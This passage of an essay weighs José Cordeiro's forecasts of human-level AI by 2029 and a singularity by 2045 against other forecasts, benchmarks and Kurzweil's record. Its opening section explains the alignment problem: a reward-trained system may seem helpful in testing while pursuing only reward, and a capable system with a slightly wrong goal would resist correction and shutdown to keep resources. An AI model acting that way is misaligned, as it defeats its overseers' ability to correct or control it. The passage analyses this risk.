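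The main objection to Cordeiro's optimism is the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want. Intelligence helps a system achieve its goals but doesn't determine what they are. Developers train modern systems largely by rewarding good behavior, and a system whose goal is to help people may behave exactly like one whose only goal is the reward, at least during testing. A system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it has more resources and isn't switched off. A highly capable system with a slightly wrong goal would therefore have a reason to resist correction, and it would be better at resisting the more capable it was.

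If developers mistook longer telomeres for rejuvenation and built a superintelligence with the goal of lengthening them, it might succeed and give its patients cancer. It could understand that the developers had wanted healthy patients and still have no reason to pursue that goal instead.

Cordeiro's reply that machines will complement people holds for a phone, which has no aims of its own, but it is hard to reconcile with his forecast that robot politicians will run governments. His better reply is that people will merge with AI, since a superintelligence that was part of us might share our aims. But he expects human-level AI to be possible from 2029 and minds to be rebuilt mainly in the 2030s, so AI could surpass people before they were able to merge with it. If the machine then did most of the thinking in a merged mind, the human part might not stay in control.

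His best available reply is that delay also causes deaths. He and Wood say that more than 100,000 people die of age-related diseases every day, or over 36 million a year. If superintelligence would cure aging, each year of delay would lead to that many deaths. An extinction risk of just under half a percentage point corresponds to the same number of expected deaths among the eight billion people alive today. Waiting a year would therefore save more of them only if the extra safety work reduced the risk by more than that. This is a serious argument, but Cordeiro can't use it and also answer "not at all", because it depends on how large the danger is.

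His co-author takes the danger much more seriously. In *The Singularity Principles*, Wood (2022) warns that the change human-level AI brings is likely to be "profoundly bad" if people are not paying attention. Cordeiro and Wood recommend this book in the same chapter of *The Death of Death* in which they tell readers not to see AI as a danger.

On his blog, Wood rejects the idea that a superintelligence would be safe because it would lack biological instincts and so be more rational. He argues that a system with any goal has logical reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources. His argument is a direct problem for Cordeiro's robot politicians, whose great advantage is supposed to be their rationality.

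Wood thinks a catastrophe would take a combination of two or more bad developments, not AI alone. *Notes from BGI24* (Wood, 2024) includes people with malign motives among the risks. Wood wants advanced AI to be open to inspection and to have limited autonomy, but he admits that neither is a complete solution and that the line between safe and dangerous systems is hard to draw. He says the work has to come well before the singularity, because afterwards "leverage is gone". If Cordeiro is right that human-level AI could arrive from 2029, there is very little time left to do it.

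## His dates beside other forecasts and AI progress

In 2014, when Cordeiro lectured in Huancayo, 2029 was a very early date for human-level AI. Some heads of AI companies now expect it by 2029 or sooner, though a large panel of experts still puts it around the middle of the century.

Kurzweil has kept his 2029 date for AGI for 27 years. On the Moonshots podcast, as quoted in TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, he recalled his 1999 forecast and said "I still predict 2029". He thought Elon Musk's date of 2026 was too early but said people might be convinced in 2027 or 2028. According to itmania.hu's Hungarian news report *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026), he stood by both 2029 and 2045 in September 2026.

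Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that he expected AGI within two to three years. By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). He proposes testing for it by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. In June he had said three to five years, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). The middle of his range moved from mid-2030 to early 2029 in about four months.

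His co-founder Shane Legg sets a lower bar, "Minimal AGI", meaning an AI that can do the kinds of thinking people can typically do. In November, Digg reported that he gave it a 65% chance of arriving before 2028 (*Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, 2026).

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the researcher Ege Erdil also gave forecasts that month. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Erdil is more cautious. In a debate Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. In such an explosion, AI systems would improve AI so quickly that they overtake every human expert.

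The latest dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records.

| Forecaster | When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 1999, repeated in 2026 | Human-level AI | 2029 |
| Cordeiro | 2014 | AI reaches human intelligence | 2029 to 2045 |
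| Hassabis | October 2026 | Full range of human cognitive abilities | About late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Legg | November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | AI better than any human expert, through an intelligence explosion | 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
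| Panel's experts | April–May 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in all mainly non-physical work | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| Panel's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2047, if before 2100 |

### Why the dates differ

The forecasts differ partly because they use different milestones. To count as AGI in the panel's question, a commercial system must outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as human labor. The panel's forecasts are also for when most of its members will agree that such a system exists, which could be some time after it does. An AI could be at Legg's level for years and still not meet the panel's definition because it falls short in one profession.

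The 2050 median also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. On that assumption, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2039. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, so the panel thinks AGI by this definition is very unlikely by 2029.

But differing definitions can't explain the whole gap. Patel's milestone requires more ability than the panel's, since the best expert in a field is well above the 90th percentile, yet he expects it about twenty years sooner.

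The timing of the survey probably matters too. The panel answered in April and May 2026, and some members may have changed their minds since. Live Science (2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that in September OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that its AI agents had found for the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations of fluid flow. Patel, who earlier in the year had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, gives AI's rapid progress in mathematics as a major reason for changing his mind.

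The same panel had underestimated AI in mathematics before. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance of AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. OpenAI published its computer-checked proof in 2026. In the 2026 survey, the median expert predicted that by December the best AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

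Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public were the most wrong, always underestimating progress. Experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months. If the same correction applied to Hassabis's forecast of two to three years, AGI would arrive between 2028 and 2035. Nobody knows whether the correction applies over longer periods, and the last few professions may be much harder to automate than mathematics.

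### How 2029 stopped being an early date

Kurzweil says that Stanford organized a conference in 2000 to discuss his prediction. By his account, reproduced on *Ray Kurzweil*, about 80% of the several hundred experts there agreed that AGI would come but thought it would take a hundred years.

That is Kurzweil's own recollection, and it makes him look good. A 2016 survey is a better guide to expert opinion at the time of Cordeiro's lectures. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace et al., 2018) reports the forecasts of 352 machine-learning researchers, who were asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2061. Kurzweil and Cordeiro's date of 2029 was therefore more than thirty years earlier than the researchers' midpoint, though the researchers did not rule it out.

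Ten years later, Legg thinks a minimal version of AGI will probably arrive before 2028, and others think AGI is already here. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man defined AGI or gave a test for it. Both run companies that profit from the belief that AGI has arrived.

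At least one of the forecasters who agree with Kurzweil started from his work, so their agreement is not fully independent confirmation of his forecast. In a 2023 interview with Patel, Legg said that he had formed his expectation of AGI in the late 2020s after reading Kurzweil's 1999 book. Legg's current estimate is still much stronger evidence than a repetition of Kurzweil's would be, because he has spent the years since building AI systems and could have changed his mind.

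### The Turing test

The version of the 2029 forecast in *The Death of Death*, that an AI will pass the Turing test, is the one most likely to have come true already. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports on 1,023 games with 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people recruited online. In each game, a judge exchanged text messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. A judge who guessed at random would mistake the AI for the person half the time.

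Judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games, so they found it more convincing than the real people. They chose Meta's LLaMa-3.1 in 56%. Both models had instructions to play a shy 19-year-old who liked internet culture and used slang. With only a basic instruction to seem human, their rates fell to 36% and 38%, respectively. Judges chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in 23% of its games, so they weren't all guessing.

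The result is solid, but it mostly shows that GPT-4.5 can sound human. Judges tested the witnesses' knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, and small talk was much more common. A gap in a witness's knowledge was one of the better reasons for judging it human, so GPT-4.5 had to hide part of what it knew to win.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tried a slower version in Finnish with no time limit, and games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. They expected GPT-5.2 to fail because models are trained on much less Finnish than English. Of the 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. Many assumed that a machine couldn't write colloquial Finnish, but those who relied on this were right only twice in 23 attempts. The sample is small, so judges who could pick the human about two times in three might still have got a result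 like this by bad luck.

Kurzweil agreed to a more demanding test than either of these experiments. In *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil bet that one would. The $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. Under the rules in *A wager on the Turing test* (Writings by Ray Kurzweil, 2002), a committee settles the detailed procedure. According to Mantic's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, three judges each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece, a total of 24 hours. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and the judges must also rank it at least as human as two of the three people.

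A judge who has two hours with one candidate can teach it a new game, return to something it said an hour earlier, or try the tricks that worked best in San Diego, such as saying something strange or telling it to ignore its instructions. A model that passed such a test would have shown much more than charm, but it would not have shown that it could do a job for a month.

The bet was unresolved in October 2025, when forecasters on the website Metaculus gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning, in response to Barnett's (2020) question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. Kurzweil has not tried to win on weak evidence. When a chatbot called Eugene Goostman supposedly passed a Turing test in 2014, he found it lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims, according to Press and Appearances' *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014).

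Kurzweil has since raised his standard for AGI. In a 2026 interview, as summarized in the Lifeboat Foundation's *The Singularity Countdown*, he treats passing the Turing test as matching only an ordinary person, and says AGI in 2029 will need expertise in thousands of fields and the ability to combine them. The change makes his forecast harder to fulfil, so it can't be an attempt to rescue the forecast. But it means that the 2029 forecasts in Cordeiro and Wood's book and in Kurzweil's latest interviews are for different things.

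### Benchmarks and real work

Cordeiro's own version, from the Peruvian talks, is that AI will reach human intelligence. Here the evidence is much more mixed.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive environments without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it. When the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) introduced the benchmark in March in *ARC-AGI-3*, people could solve every environment and the best models scored under 1%. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that by November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models.

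In September, the earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% when the software preserved its reasoning from one request to the next, according to AGI Society. Much of what looked like a limit on the model's intelligence came from losing its reasoning between requests. Even so, ARC Prize warns against treating a perfect score as proof of AGI. The warning is sensible because learning an unfamiliar puzzle quickly is only one of the things people do.

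Epoch AI ran a very different test in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). It gave six recent models tasks from its own research work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

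An average of 82% with no passes is possible because a report can be four-fifths right and still have a fault that means the manager has to redo it. The test covers only one organization's work, and two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. Still, human-level AI should be able to do an ordinary research job, and in November 2026 the best public models could not quite do this one.

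Results on ARC-AGI-3 support the claim that AI can match people at learning something new in a short, well-defined setting. Epoch AI's result is evidence against the claim that human-level AI has already arrived, but much weaker evidence against its arrival by 2029. The best models went from under 1% to at least 70% on ARC-AGI-3's standard setup in eight months. A successor to Claude Fable 5.2 could plausibly gain the 18 points that Fable lacked on Epoch AI's test within three years, though the last few points may be the hardest to gain.

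What happens in those three years depends partly on how much of the research AI does itself. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which Epoch AI found tend to rate their own output above better human work. If the figure is even roughly right, it is the strongest evidence for an early date, because AI that speeds up AI research could bring the other milestones forward. It doesn't establish that Claude is a human-level researcher, because a company naturally hands over its easiest work first.

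### What credit he would deserve

If human-level AI arrives in 2029, Cordeiro will have told audiences so at least 15 years in advance, when most researchers expected a much longer wait. He will deserve some credit for believing Kurzweil over the average expert, since choosing whom to believe is a skill.

He would deserve only modest credit, since the date was not his. He also gave no probabilities, so we cannot tell whether he thought 2029 was likely or merely possible. If he had spread his 2014 forecast evenly over the years from 2029 to 2045, each year would have had about a 6% chance, and 2029 would have been the earliest year in his range.

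Cordeiro also apparently did not foresee how AI would advance. He counted transistors and neurons, while Kurzweil relied on brain research, and neither seems to have predicted that the breakthrough would come from training networks to continue text. If a forecaster gets a date right for the wrong reasons, that success is a poor guide to the next forecast. But both argued generally that more computing power would make intelligent machines possible, and language models did need enormous amounts of it.

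Cordeiro relied on Kurzweil, so Kurzweil's record matters. In 2017 Kurzweil told Fortune that 86% of his 147 predictions for 2009 had been correct, 78% of them to the exact year, and named self-driving cars as a miss. He graded these himself. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, asked volunteers to grade the 2009 predictions, and they rated fewer than half true or weakly true (*Assessing Kurzweil: the results*, 2013). In a second exercise, *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019: the results* (2020), the volunteers rated more than half plainly false.

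Both sets come from the 1999 book, so Kurzweil did worse the further ahead he looked. In 2014 this would have been a good reason to doubt a prediction for 2029. It matters less now, because what current AI systems can do is far better evidence about 2029 than whether Kurzweil was right about the gadgets of 2009.

### What to watch for before 2045

In *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), the Australian economist John Quiggin, who reviewed Kurzweil's book in 2005, compares superhuman AI to fusion power, which is always said to be 20 years away. The joke is fair to a lot of AI forecasting but not to Kurzweil, who has kept his date for the singularity at 2045. That was 40 years away when Quiggin reviewed the book and is now 19 years away.

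The later date, 2045, could be too late. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in December 2026 that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", though Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, notes that the term has no agreed threshold. If Patel is right about 2030, another 15 years before the singularity seems a long time, because AI better than every expert, including every AI researcher, would presumably change the world beyond recognition before 2045.

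For 2045 to be about right, something has to slow AI down after it reaches human level. One sign would be AI doing nearly all the research at the leading companies while progress continued at its old pace, because experiments still took months or chips were scarce. If that lasted through the 2030s, even 2045 would start to look too early.

Economic growth should also become much faster before a singularity if machines can do most work and people let them. World output now grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in roughly 23 years. If it is still growing at that rate in 2040, a singularity in 2045 would be unlikely. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave, on average, an 11% chance that AI would rank with the rise of humans in importance by 2040, and a 24% chance that it would rank with agriculture.

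Kurzweil's version of 2045 also requires people to merge with AI, which is harder to check. He expects intelligence to increase a thousandfold according to the Lifeboat Foundation summary, and up to a millionfold according to itmania.hu, but nobody has a unit for measuring either gain. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he calls putting language into a machine "a way of us expanding who we are". By that standard, anyone who uses a chatbot has begun to merge with AI. A much better sign of merging would be a brain implant that let healthy people reason far better than anyone could with a separate computer. If no such implant existed by the late 2030s, Kurzweil's prediction for 2045 would be very doubtful, even if machines were superintelligent.

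Governments might also prevent the singularity. In the same interview, Altman said that they would need to limit how intelligent AI gets relative to people, so that people can still understand it and predict what will happen. If they succeeded, 2045 could pass without a singularity even if engineers knew how to bring one about. Cordeiro's forecast would then be wrong even if he had been right about the technology, because he has been telling audiences when the singularity will happen, not when it will become possible.
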